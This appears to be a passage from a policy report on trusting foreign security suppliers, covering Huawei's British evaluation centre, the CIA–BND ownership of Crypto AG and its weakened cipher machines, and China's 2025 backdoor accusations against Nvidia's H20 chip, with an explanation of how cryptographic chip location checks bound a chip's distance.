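One finding concerned OpenSSL, a widely used free library of code for encrypting connections. Programmers regularly find flaws in it, so a careful company keeps one up-to-date copy in each product. The first version of Huawei's software had 70 full copies of four releases, plus 304 partial copies. To fix one flaw, an engineer would have had to find every copy. The second version had only six full copies, a big improvement, but it still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

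Another problem was unsafe handling of memory. Some commands in the C programming language copy data without checking that it fits, and Huawei's rules required programmers to use safer ones. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 11% of the direct calls to copy memory and 22% of those to copy text still used the unsafe commands.

In places the programmers had redefined the name of a safe command so that it ran the unsafe one. Someone skimming the code would see the safe name and miss the problem. The Board thought that developers might be trying to "hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". This looks more like programmers getting around a ban on a command they still wanted to use than like sabotage.

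The following year the centre found critical flaws in equipment that connects homes and offices to the network, and operators had to take what the Board called "extraordinary action". Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but in the process it added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. A company secretly working for Chinese intelligence would presumably be more careful when it knew that GCHQ was about to check its work.

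Huawei rejected a report from the centre in 2016 that described many of the problems with its build process. It later accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The Board called the money a "proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It asked for a plan to repair just the 4G base station and extended the deadline twice, the second time by four weeks, but still didn't get a plan that the NCSC would accept.

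A Huawei spokesperson responded to the 2020 report by calling for all suppliers to face an equally robust benchmark, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. This was a fair point, because nobody published a similar study of Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's main competitors. The British reports show that Huawei's code broke the company's own rules, but not that it was worse than its competitors' code.

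### Limited assurance and the question of state interference

From 2018 the Board told the government that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain was managing the risks from Huawei. This meant that the inspectors knew the equipment already in British networks fairly well, including its flaws, and could tell Huawei how to repair it in an emergency. But they couldn't promise the same for new products unless Huawei changed how it made software.

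| Year examined | Products evaluated | Builds matched to source code | The Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | 1, which no operator could install | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | Known problems mostly repaired, no overall improvement in quality |

In 2019 and 2020 the NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and wrote that it did not believe they came from Chinese state interference. In 2020 it added that, as far as it knew, nobody had exploited that set of vulnerabilities in Britain.

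I think this judgement deserves a lot of weight, because the NCSC had better access to the code than any other outsider and no reason to flatter Huawei. But it applies only to the defects the inspectors found, so it doesn't rule out a planted weakness in Huawei's products. China's spies might not have needed to plant anything, since the centre sent its findings to Huawei's headquarters, where the Chinese state could have demanded to see them.

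Huawei had a similar reason to worry about Britain. It gave its full source code to a centre directed by part of GCHQ, and many other countries used its equipment. There is no public evidence that GCHQ used the centre's findings to break into foreign networks, but an inspector who finds a flaw could use it that way. Any two rivals who inspect each other's security products would face this problem, and a promise to report every flaw is hard to check.

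The NCSC maintained, correctly, that finding so many problems showed the system was working, since finding them was the centre's job. But the centre needed around 40 people with rare skills and top security clearances to keep up with one supplier in one country, and they could offer at most limited assurance.

### The American measures

The United States never tried anything like the Banbury centre. In October 2012 the House of Representatives' intelligence committee published an investigation of Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier. It advised the government to keep both companies' equipment out of sensitive systems and urged private operators to buy elsewhere. The committee considered outside inspection but rejected it, arguing that finding every serious flaw in a complex product was already an enormous task, and that finding one a clever insider had deliberately hidden was close to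 impossible. The British results support this argument fairly well.

The evidence the committee published did not fully support its conclusions. The committee complained that Huawei had not properly explained its ties to the Chinese government and Communist Party, and cited allegations from former employees, but kept further material in a classified annex. Huawei replied that the committee had relied on rumour and had not substantiated its concerns.

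In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment and, starting in 2020, from doing business with contractors that used it. Huawei sued, arguing as Kaspersky had that Congress was punishing it without a trial, and also lost. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with controlled American technology. The department mainly cited an indictment accusing Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran, which was unrelated to backdoors.

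The Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, barred operators from spending federal subsidies on Huawei's equipment and in November 2022 stopped approving new Huawei equipment for sale. Small rural operators had already bought a lot of the company's equipment because it was cheap. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help them replace it, but the regulator put the cost at nearly $5 billion, and Congress did not cover the gap until December 2024.

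American officials have made more specific claims, mostly to newspapers. In February 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported their claim that Huawei could secretly access mobile networks through the interfaces that operators build for police wiretaps. In December 2021 Bloomberg reported, citing former officials, that Australia had found malicious code in a Huawei software update in 2012. The code had reportedly copied communications, sent them to China and deleted itself after a few days. The officials said Chinese spies had infiltrated the technicians who maintained the equipment, and Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's leaders knew. Huawei denied the claims in both reports.

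Neither story came with code or logs that outsiders could examine, so both remain allegations. The Australian one, if true, is the worst case for inspection, because the malicious code would have arrived in a software update and disappeared before most inspectors looked. Inspectors in Banbury would not have seen it in the source code Huawei supplied.

### The NSA's operation against Huawei

In the best-documented break-in involving Huawei, the company was the victim. In March 2014 the New York Times and the German magazine Der Spiegel reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. The NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, in an operation called Shotgiant. It read employees' emails, including those of the founder, Ren Zhengfei, and according to Der Spiegel it also obtained the source code of some products.

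The NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei was working with the Chinese military, and to learn how to exploit Huawei's equipment to spy on the countries that bought it. The published documents did not settle whether Huawei was working with the military. A Huawei spokesman said it was ironic that the Americans were doing what they had always accused China of doing through Huawei.

The White House replied that it did not pass stolen secrets to American companies to help them compete, but Huawei's complaint was about the spying itself. Still, the operation shows that Western buyers' fear was realistic, because a major intelligence agency had seen Huawei's network equipment as a good way to spy on its users. Chinese agencies could see the same opportunity, and they could get Huawei's help without breaking in.

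### Why Britain changed course in 2020

In January 2020 Britain still planned to allow Huawei equipment in its networks, within limits. According to a government paper published by the UK Parliament, high-risk suppliers would have to stay out of the core of the network and away from sensitive sites, and could provide at most 35% of the access network, which connects phones and homes. Operators would also need an NCSC-approved plan for managing the risk, and in Huawei's case the evaluation centre was a central part of that plan.

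On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department tightened its sanctions on Huawei. It barred companies anywhere in the world from using controlled American tools to make chips Huawei had designed, unless they had a licence. The NCSC explained in its analysis of the change that being on the Entity List had hurt Huawei less than Washington hoped. Huawei had stockpiled components and was replacing American chips with ones it designed itself. Equipment was also usually exempt from the controls if American products and technology made up no more than 25% of it.

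The Banbury centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was itself on the Entity List, so Huawei might not be allowed to send the centre's inspectors the products and binaries they were supposed to examine. American sanctions meant to contain Huawei had stopped Britain from checking Huawei's equipment. Moving the centre into a separate company could solve that.

The change in Huawei's products was a bigger problem. Huawei would have to redesign them around other companies' chips or help create a chip industry without American technology, which the NCSC called a "truly Herculean" task. The NCSC expected the resulting equipment to be worse and harder to repair. The inspectors would have had to study unfamiliar design tools as well as the products, and they couldn't hire enough people to do it. Years of knowledge about Huawei's flaws would be much less useful for equipment redesigned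 in a hurry.

In July 2020 the government announced that Huawei equipment would have to be removed from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. The NCSC did not recommend banning all Huawei equipment. Only Nokia and Huawei then supplied fibre equipment to British homes on a large scale, and the NCSC judged that depending on Nokia alone would be more dangerous than keeping Huawei for a while. It also advised against removing all the existing equipment quickly.

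The published case for the reversal rests almost entirely on the sanctions and doesn't mention any new backdoor or evidence of spying. Politics surely mattered too, since Washington had lobbied hard against Huawei and 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over the issue in March. Perhaps the sanctions gave ministers a respectable reason for what they already wanted to do. But the NCSC's argument makes sense even without those political motives, because inspection relies on knowledge of a product built up over time, and the US sanctions had just forced the product to change.

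The government gave a wider set of reasons in October 2022, when it made the policy legally binding. Its *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* begins with China's cyberattacks on Britain and with Chinese law, which can require companies to take part in harmful activities. The state could also give orders to Huawei's employees without the company's knowledge. The notice then lists poor engineering, sanctions and Huawei's market share, which in July 2019 was about 44% in fibre and 35% in mobile access. The reasons concerning China are the jurisdiction test, but they were just as true in January 2020, when Britain was prepared to let Huawei stay.

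The accompanying announcement, the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), gave the sanctions as the main reason for removing Huawei. It gave 35 operators until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei from the core of their networks and until the end of 2027 to remove it from 5G altogether.

The centre moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, in November 2020. Huawei still owned it indirectly, but the new company was not on the Entity List. The Board's last published annual report appears to be from June 2021, so the centre's present condition is unclear. The UK government's *Huawei Draft Designated Vendor Direction* would have required operators to send their remaining Huawei equipment to the centre. The final version requires only that someone evaluate it under the "relevant Risk Mitigation Strategy". Huawei's equipment can stay in parts of the fibre network, so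 evaluation must continue, but the public can no longer follow it as it could between 2015 and 2021.

### The European Union and non-technical risk

The European Union has been moving towards a law that would make inspections like Britain's less important. Charalambous and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, trace the idea to the Union's 5G Security Toolbox of 2020, a set of measures that member states could use to protect their networks. It recommended that governments consider a supplier's ties to a foreign state as well as its products, but left most decisions to them. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act (CSA2) that would go further.

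CSA2 deals with what the Commission calls non-technical risk, which comes from a supplier's situation, such as who owns it and which government can give it orders. This is much the same as the jurisdiction test. Britain's inspectors spent ten years assessing technical risk, but their findings could not remove the risk that came from Huawei being based in China.

The EU's draft would shut high-risk suppliers out of 18 critical sectors, including energy and transport, according to Yang Fan of the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, quoted in the Global Times article *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026). The draft would also let the EU officially name whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Yang said Chinese businesses thought the plan went beyond what security required and broke world trade rules.

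Member states have reportedly dropped the proposed power to designate countries as cyber security risks. Le Monde Informatique (*Cybersecurity Act*, 2026) reported this on 30 November, and Kitson (*EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks*, 2026) did so three days later. The rule could have applied to any country outside the Union, though China was the obvious candidate. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique, and CSA2 is not yet law.

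The change lets European governments avoid a public quarrel with Beijing, but it may not help Huawei much. Regulators who can't blacklist China could still restrict a company because China controls it. They would probably have to justify restrictions for each supplier separately, so a supplier would at least have a specific case to contest.

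## Crypto AG, the cipher machine maker secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence

The Swiss company Crypto AG made cipher machines that scrambled diplomatic and military messages so that only someone with the right key could read them. From 1970 its secret owners, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, sold many of its customers machines whose encryption the two agencies could break. This is proven, largely by evidence from the spies involved, whereas nobody has published proof that Kaspersky or Huawei spied on customers for a government.

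The CIA completed a 96-page internal history of the operation in 2004, and German officials compiled their own account in 2008. Journalists from the Washington Post (Miller, *The intelligence coup of the century*, 2020), the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF obtained both and reported on them in February 2020. The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services (GPDel) then questioned 32 current and former officials and searched old Swiss intelligence files. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found no reason to doubt that the CIA history was authentic, though some details about Switzerland were wrong. The histories may exaggerate the operation's successes, since they reflect the views of the people who ran it, but the Swiss files independently confirm who owned the company and that it exported weak machines.

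### From a handshake to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded the company, made his fortune from a portable cipher machine that the American army used in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he designed a better one, the CX-52, whose messages American codebreakers struggled to read. Miller reports that in 1951 Hagelin had dinner in Washington with his friend William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker, and agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved and weaker ones to everyone else.

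*Operation RUBICON*, from the online Crypto Museum, whose founders advised the journalists on technical matters, describes a messier start. In its account, American officials turned down Friedman's proposals, but Hagelin acted as if they had accepted. In 1957, with unsold stock piling up, he quietly sold 347 of the new machines to countries that were not supposed to have them. He signed an agreement with the CIA in 1960.

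Until the mid-1960s, the Americans had mainly controlled who could buy good machines. Crypto AG then had to switch from gears to electronic circuits, which its engineers knew little about, and the NSA designed the cipher for its first electronic model.

By the end of the decade Hagelin was nearly 80, and French and West German intelligence both wanted his company. The CIA joined the West Germans and insisted on shutting out the French. In June 1970 the two agencies bought Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs, then about $5.75 million, and took half each. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that carried no names. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA. If anyone pressed the company about its ownership, the German company Siemens, which advised Crypto AG, could pretend to be the owner. Sales more than tripled in five years, so customers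 were paying for the operation that read their messages. According to the German history, the BND delivered the CIA's share of the profits in cash in an underground car park.

### How the agencies weakened the machines

An electronic cipher machine of this period used a secret key to produce a long stream of ones and zeros that looked random, and added the stream to the message. The receiver's machine used the same key to produce the same stream and subtract it. This method is safe only if an outsider can't predict the stream.

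The stream came from shift registers, which are rows of bits that move along one place at each step. The bit that drops off the end joins the stream, and the circuit fills the empty place at the other end by adding bits from chosen positions. A simple register with 16 places can run for up to 65,535 steps before it repeats, but a bad choice of positions makes it repeat much sooner. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a clever mathematician could design a circuit whose stream looked endless but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. If one stretch of stream scrambles two passages, a codebreaker can subtract one scrambled passage from the other. This cancels out the stream and leaves a mixture of the two original texts, which is much easier to untangle.

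The NSA still had to intercept and decrypt each message, because most of the machines had no secret password and did not send their keys to Washington. But the weakness in the machines could cut months of codebreaking to seconds. The company made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a weak one for the rest.

After 1979 the agencies followed written principles for weak ciphers, which Miller quotes from the German history. The flaw had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if someone found it, easy to pass off as human error. Decades later, GitHub called such a flaw a "bugdoor".

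The company's engineers, who didn't know who owned it, kept noticing weaknesses in its machines. Jürg Spörndli worked out that he could break one series if he knew 100 characters of the original message. Peter Frutiger, the head of development, fixed the weaknesses in the machines that Syria was using, and the chief executive fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Mengia Caflisch designed a cipher so strong that managers had to stop the production line. Fifty machines already contained it, and the company sold them to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

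### What the customers gave away

Miller counts more than 120 customer countries, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, gives over sixty. Crypto Museum lists 62 countries that the documents identify as targets, which may explain the lower number. The customers included Iran, India, Pakistan, the Vatican and several military governments in Latin America.

At times, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG's machines. Around 1980, according to Crypto Museum, the NSA could read 96% of the messages it intercepted from the electronic models that the agencies had influenced. For new machines from Gretag, a Swiss rival that the agencies didn't control, the figure was about 7%. That gap is probably the best available measure of how much the weak ciphers helped the NSA.

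In 1978 the NSA read the messages Egypt's president sent home while he was negotiating peace with Israel at Camp David. During the Iran hostage crisis, President Carter regularly asked how Tehran was reacting to the latest proposals, and the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, said he could answer about 85% of the time. The agencies also read more than 19,000 Iranian messages during Iran's war with Iraq and caught Libyan officials congratulating themselves on the bombing of a Berlin disco in 1986. The Americans also spied on allies, including Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, which upset the West Germans.

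Accounts differ on the operation's role in the Falklands War of 1982, when Argentina used the machines. The CIA history credits it with helping Britain, but Crypto Museum reports that the NSA refused to help and that the Dutch navy showed the British how to break the machines.

### Why the deception lasted

Hagelin had moved his business to Switzerland for the lower taxes and looser export rules, but the country's neutrality also made customers less suspicious. GPDel observed that other states have little reason to expect a threat from Switzerland, and that companies based there benefit from its image.

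Most buyers also couldn't test how secure the machines were. A foreign ministry can easily check that one machine correctly decrypts what another has encrypted, but it would struggle to work out how long the NSA would need to break the encryption, because that depends on the mathematics of the cipher and on what the NSA knows.

Even the Swiss government failed to establish whether Crypto AG's machines were rigged. In 1977 the company's former head of development told the Swiss police that it belonged to American and German intelligence and was planting weaknesses in its machines. Army specialists wanted to examine a machine from abroad but didn't obtain a suitable one until 1982. A year later, despite having an insider's account of what to look for, they concluded that they could neither prove the accusation, which was true, nor conclusively refute it. They did find that the circuits didn't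 match the description in the user documentation.

Some customers found weaknesses anyway. When the Argentine navy discovered one in 1979, the company immediately offered a repair that the NSA had designed, which for one model was three replacement memory chips. The new cipher was harder to break, but the NSA could still break it. An honest supplier would also have apologised and sent new chips, so the Argentines could not judge the company's motives from its response.

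That year the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, to design weaknesses that were harder to detect and to deal with worried customers. After the Falklands War, the Argentines suspected that their machines were compromised, and Widman flew to Buenos Aires. He told them that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler but that their main cipher machines were unbreakable, and they believed him and kept buying.

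Changing suppliers didn't necessarily help. Egypt turned to the Austrian company Mils Electronic, which, according to Crypto Museum, was also under Western intelligence's control, though how much is unclear. Meanwhile, Crypto AG and its owners spread damaging stories about Gretag, whose machines were secure.

### The arrest of Hans Bühler

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's best salesmen, on a business trip to Tehran. He did not know that he was selling weak machines. Iran held him for nine months and released him after the company paid $1 million. The BND secretly supplied the money, because the United States had a policy against paying ransoms.

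Miller writes that Iran was acting on old suspicions about the machines. According to Crypto Museum, however, the Iranians accused Bühler of spying, bribery and illegal use of alcohol without mentioning the machines. It says the CIA later concluded that they had probably wanted a hostage to exchange for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. That motive would help explain why Iran went back to buying from Crypto AG almost immediately.

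The company fired Bühler in 1993, and he took his suspicions to the press. Swiss police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any tampering with machines. The police also tried to find out who owned Crypto AG, but traced it only to a Liechtenstein foundation with West German money in it. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 who the owners were, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the company.

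The publicity frightened the Germans, who agreed in 1993 to sell their half to the CIA for $17 million. At least six countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun published details of the NSA's dealings with the company, whose chief executive dismissed the report as invention. Other customers stayed, and the CIA kept the company until 2018, when it sold off what was left. The security expert Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, wrote that the rigging had long been known and only the documents were new. Governments that had ignored the earlier warnings said little in 2020, and Swissinfo suggested that any comment would have meant admitting their own negligence.

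### What caution did for the Soviet Union and China

The Soviet Union and China, the two most important targets, never bought the machines. Miller reports that they suspected the company's ties to the West, and The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature of US* (2020) adds that they relied on their own cryptography. Their suspicion was correct, and they avoided the losses that Iran and Argentina suffered.

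Moscow and Beijing distrusted Crypto AG and could refuse its machines because they had the mathematicians and factories to make their own. Iran, Egypt and Argentina also had doubts about the company, but they kept buying foreign machines because they couldn't easily make good ones themselves. A cipher built at home isn't automatically safe, though. Crypto Museum's account implies that the Americans and British could read important Soviet messages until 1948, when the Russians changed all their systems.

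The protection was also incomplete, because the CIA learned a good deal about both countries by reading what other governments wrote about their dealings with them. Crypto Museum's list of targets includes Hungary, Romania, Czechoslovakia and Vietnam, though some may have become customers only after the Cold War, when the company began selling to the former Eastern Bloc.

The case therefore supports refusing a rival's security product when a state can make an equally good one itself. It gives less support for refusing a defence the state can't build, because going without may leave the state open to other attackers.

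### Why a neutral supplier was not a safe one

Crypto AG was based in Switzerland but controlled by owners in Washington and Munich, so a buyer who applied the jurisdiction test would have wrongly classed it as Swiss. The test works only if the buyer knows who controls the supplier. The Swiss police couldn't find that out about Crypto AG, even with legal powers and a year to investigate.

Once neutral Switzerland's intelligence service knew about the weak machines, it set out to break their encryption itself, and it later received the technical details it needed with American consent. GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did. It also found that the law in force in 2020 still allowed Swiss intelligence and a foreign service to use a Swiss company together to spy on other countries. The intelligence service told no defence minister about Crypto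 AG until 2019, so before then a minister could have sincerely assured a foreign customer that the company could be trusted.

Arguably, the problem was secrecy rather than neutrality. Gretag was also Swiss, and the NSA could read very little of what was sent on Gretag's newer machines. The Swiss government bought from Crypto AG too and, as far as GPDel could establish, never received a weak machine. But the Swiss had experts who could check the machines and influence their design, and most foreign customers did not. GPDel concluded that Switzerland should not buy its encryption from foreign suppliers at all. It wanted suppliers that were demonstrably Swiss-owned and that developed and built their products in Switzerland.

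Suppose the United States and China asked a company in a neutral country to guard both countries' AI model weights. The company's home government might have less reason to steal them than either rival would. But the American and Chinese intelligence services, two of the most capable in the world, would each have a strong reason to buy the company, infiltrate it or recruit its chief mathematician, and each would worry that the other already had. Neutrality might make the company acceptable to both sides, but they would still need to know who owned it and be able to test its work themselves.

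### Why one proven case does not convict other suppliers

Crypto AG shows that a government can secretly run a security company for decades, deceive most of its staff and survive several investigations. This is a good reason to give less weight to clean inspections and confident denials. But the same reasoning applies to suppliers from every country, so the case can't show which of them are guilty.

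The evidence against Crypto AG includes its owners' internal histories, Swiss intelligence files and the testimony of engineers who found the flaws. The public accusations against Kaspersky and Nvidia lack comparable evidence. The CIA had to buy Crypto AG to control it because it couldn't give orders to a Swiss company, whereas the worry about Kaspersky and Nvidia is that their own governments can give them orders.

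Rumours are a poor substitute for this sort of evidence, because intelligence agencies can start them. A government that believed the stories about Gretag in the 1980s might well have given up a secure machine and bought a weak one from Crypto AG.

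## Nvidia's H20 chip, Chinese backdoor accusations and American chip tracking

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for Chinese customers. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. It pointed to American politicians who wanted exported chips to report their location, and to American experts who had apparently said that Nvidia already knew how to do this.

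The case against Nvidia is far weaker than the one against Crypto AG. But the politicians' plans were real, and Congress is now close to passing one. Nvidia itself has started requiring some foreign customers to run software that shows where their chips are.

### A chip designed around the export rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded by making weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20, which it began selling in 2024. The H20 did only about a seventh as many calculations per second as the H100, a chip from the same family that Nvidia couldn't sell to China, but its memory was slightly faster. Faster memory helps in running a finished model, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's weights from memory.

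In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it had ordered for the Chinese market. The administration reversed the decision in July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the reversal during a visit to Beijing, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). The company expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s.

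Many members of Congress disliked the reversal. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could use American chips to train AI models for its military. A group of leading Democratic senators wrote that chips like the H20 gave China capabilities its own chips could not. American politicians were still arguing over the sales when the Chinese government began to question whether it wanted the H20.

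### What the regulator alleged

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the block ended. The regulator's short statement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), said that serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips. It also said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking and location functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to hand over supporting material.

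The regulator didn't name the experts or describe a flaw. It also didn't say that anyone could track an H20 or switch it off. A company can have mature tracking and shutdown technology without building it into a particular product, but some reports blurred this difference. According to Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025), the regulator had asserted that the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability because of tracking and shutdown technologies built into the chip.

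The regulator probably got its ideas from American proposals for controlling chips. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had worked as a particle physicist and designed several chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed. About a week before the summons, the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. An official in Beijing could easily have read "existing" as an admission that the chips already had such features.

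Foster was probably talking about the components needed for a location check, though. A chip that holds a secret key and can sign messages with it has most of them, but someone still has to write and install software that responds to a distant server, and run that server. Foster's remarks don't show that anyone had done this for the H20s in China, and they offer even less support for the claim about remote shutdown.

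Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that the chips had no kill switches or spyware either. He argued that nobody should build such things into chips, because hackers would find and use them.

The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had meanwhile called on Nvidia to provide convincing proof that its chips were safe. It is hard to imagine what proof Nvidia could have given. Swiss army specialists once had an insider's account of how Crypto AG rigged its cipher machines, and they still couldn't establish whether it was true by examining one. The H20, with tens of billions of transistors, is far more complex than those machines.

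The summons did Nvidia little direct harm. Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty, and Geopolitechs put Nvidia's likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The danger was that a formal cybersecurity review might follow. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after it began. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

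### What happened to the sales

Sales of the H20 never recovered in China. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the American block took full effect. In the quarter that ended in October, after the block had ended, it sold about $50 million worth. Its finance chief said large orders had never arrived, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition within China.

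In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It had still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

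The regulator doesn't appear to have published any findings about the H20 since the summons. The accusation may still have hurt sales, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the official advice against buying the chip, the American licensing rules and competition from Huawei.

### Real fear, leverage and help for Chinese chipmakers

There are good reasons to think the fear was real. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that manufacturers of foreign chips could use backdoors to switch on cameras and microphones or to collect data. The NSA had also broken into Huawei, partly to learn how to exploit its equipment. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had been hiding location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate devices, not part of Nvidia's chips, but the report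 is unlikely to have eased Beijing's fears.

China had more reason to fear remote shutdown than tracking. American politicians wanted to track chips that had reached China illegally, but the H20 was legal there. The proposed system would show only which country a chip was in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Tracking an H20 sold to China would therefore mostly have confirmed that it was still there. A kill switch would be far more useful to the United States, because it could stop Chinese data centres during a crisis. A kill switch designed for the H100 could also have ended up in the H20, since the two chips are closely related. But the regulator offered no evidence that either chip had one.

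Many Chinese buyers seem to have been less worried than the regulator, since smugglers kept finding customers for Nvidia's better chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had shut down a ring that exported at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Amo. The official fear could still have been genuine, because a company that wants to train a chatbot may accept a risk that would be foolish for an army.

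The timing suggests that Beijing also wanted leverage. The two governments were holding trade talks, and a summons is a threat that a government can quietly drop or turn into a full review. The Micron case had led to direct talks between senior American politicians and the Chinese government. China's Ministry of Commerce also denied that the United States had lifted the H20 block at China's request. If Washington wanted to present the H20 as a concession, Beijing benefited from treating the chip as a security problem and denying that it had asked for it.

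Beijing's wish to help Chinese chipmakers probably explains more of what followed. Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the American treasury and commerce secretaries, had said publicly that the H20 wasn't an advanced chip and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in the Chinese market. This gave Beijing an obvious reason to refuse it. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials discouraged purchases partly because they found Lutnick's comments insulting. In November 2025, according to Reuters, the government told data centres that received state money to use only Chinese AI chips. The order helped Huawei whether or not the H20 was safe. The Ministry of State Security had recommended the same thing for people in sensitive jobs, so the order served both industrial and security policy.

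All three explanations are probably partly true. The least likely explanation is that China had found a backdoor in the H20. China could have done enormous damage to Nvidia and embarrassed Washington by publishing it, though an intelligence service might prefer to keep such a discovery secret and use it. More likely, Chinese officials worried about what the American government could make Nvidia do later. The United States had applied the same jurisdiction test to Kaspersky a year earlier, and Nvidia could do no more than Kaspersky to pass it.

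### How a location check works

Location verification means checking where a chip is, for example by timing its replies. Under Foster's plan, chips would prove their presence by answering cryptographic challenges, according to S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025). Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly does something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft.

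The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and records the matching public key, which can confirm that a signature came from that chip but can't be used to forge one. Someone trusted by the government doing the checking then sets up servers at known places. To check a chip, a server sends it a long random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. A valid signature shows which chip replied, and the response time puts an upper limit on its distance from the server.

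Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signals have travelled at most 200*t* km in total. Half of that was the outward journey, so:

maximum distance = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* km

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A server in Singapore sends the chip a message and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, which means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The nearest point on the Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The reply time therefore rules out mainland China, though it doesn't show whether the chip is in Johor or Kuala Lumpur.

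The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables don't run straight, network equipment delays signals and the chip takes time to sign. A cautious checker would also allow for faster connections. Signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond by radio and in some newer hollow-core fibres. At that speed, a reply within 10 milliseconds could come from up to 1,500 km away, which still rules out the mainland. If several servers check the same chip, it must be inside all of their circles, which narrows down the area.

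The owner of a chip can add delay but can't remove it. If he held back the reply from Johor for 30 milliseconds, the server could no longer rule out China. He couldn't make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it were in Johor, because no signal travels faster than light and the chip can't sign the number before receiving it. The number has to be random because, if the owner could predict it, he could have his chip in Shenzhen sign the answers in advance and leave them on an ordinary computer in Singapore.

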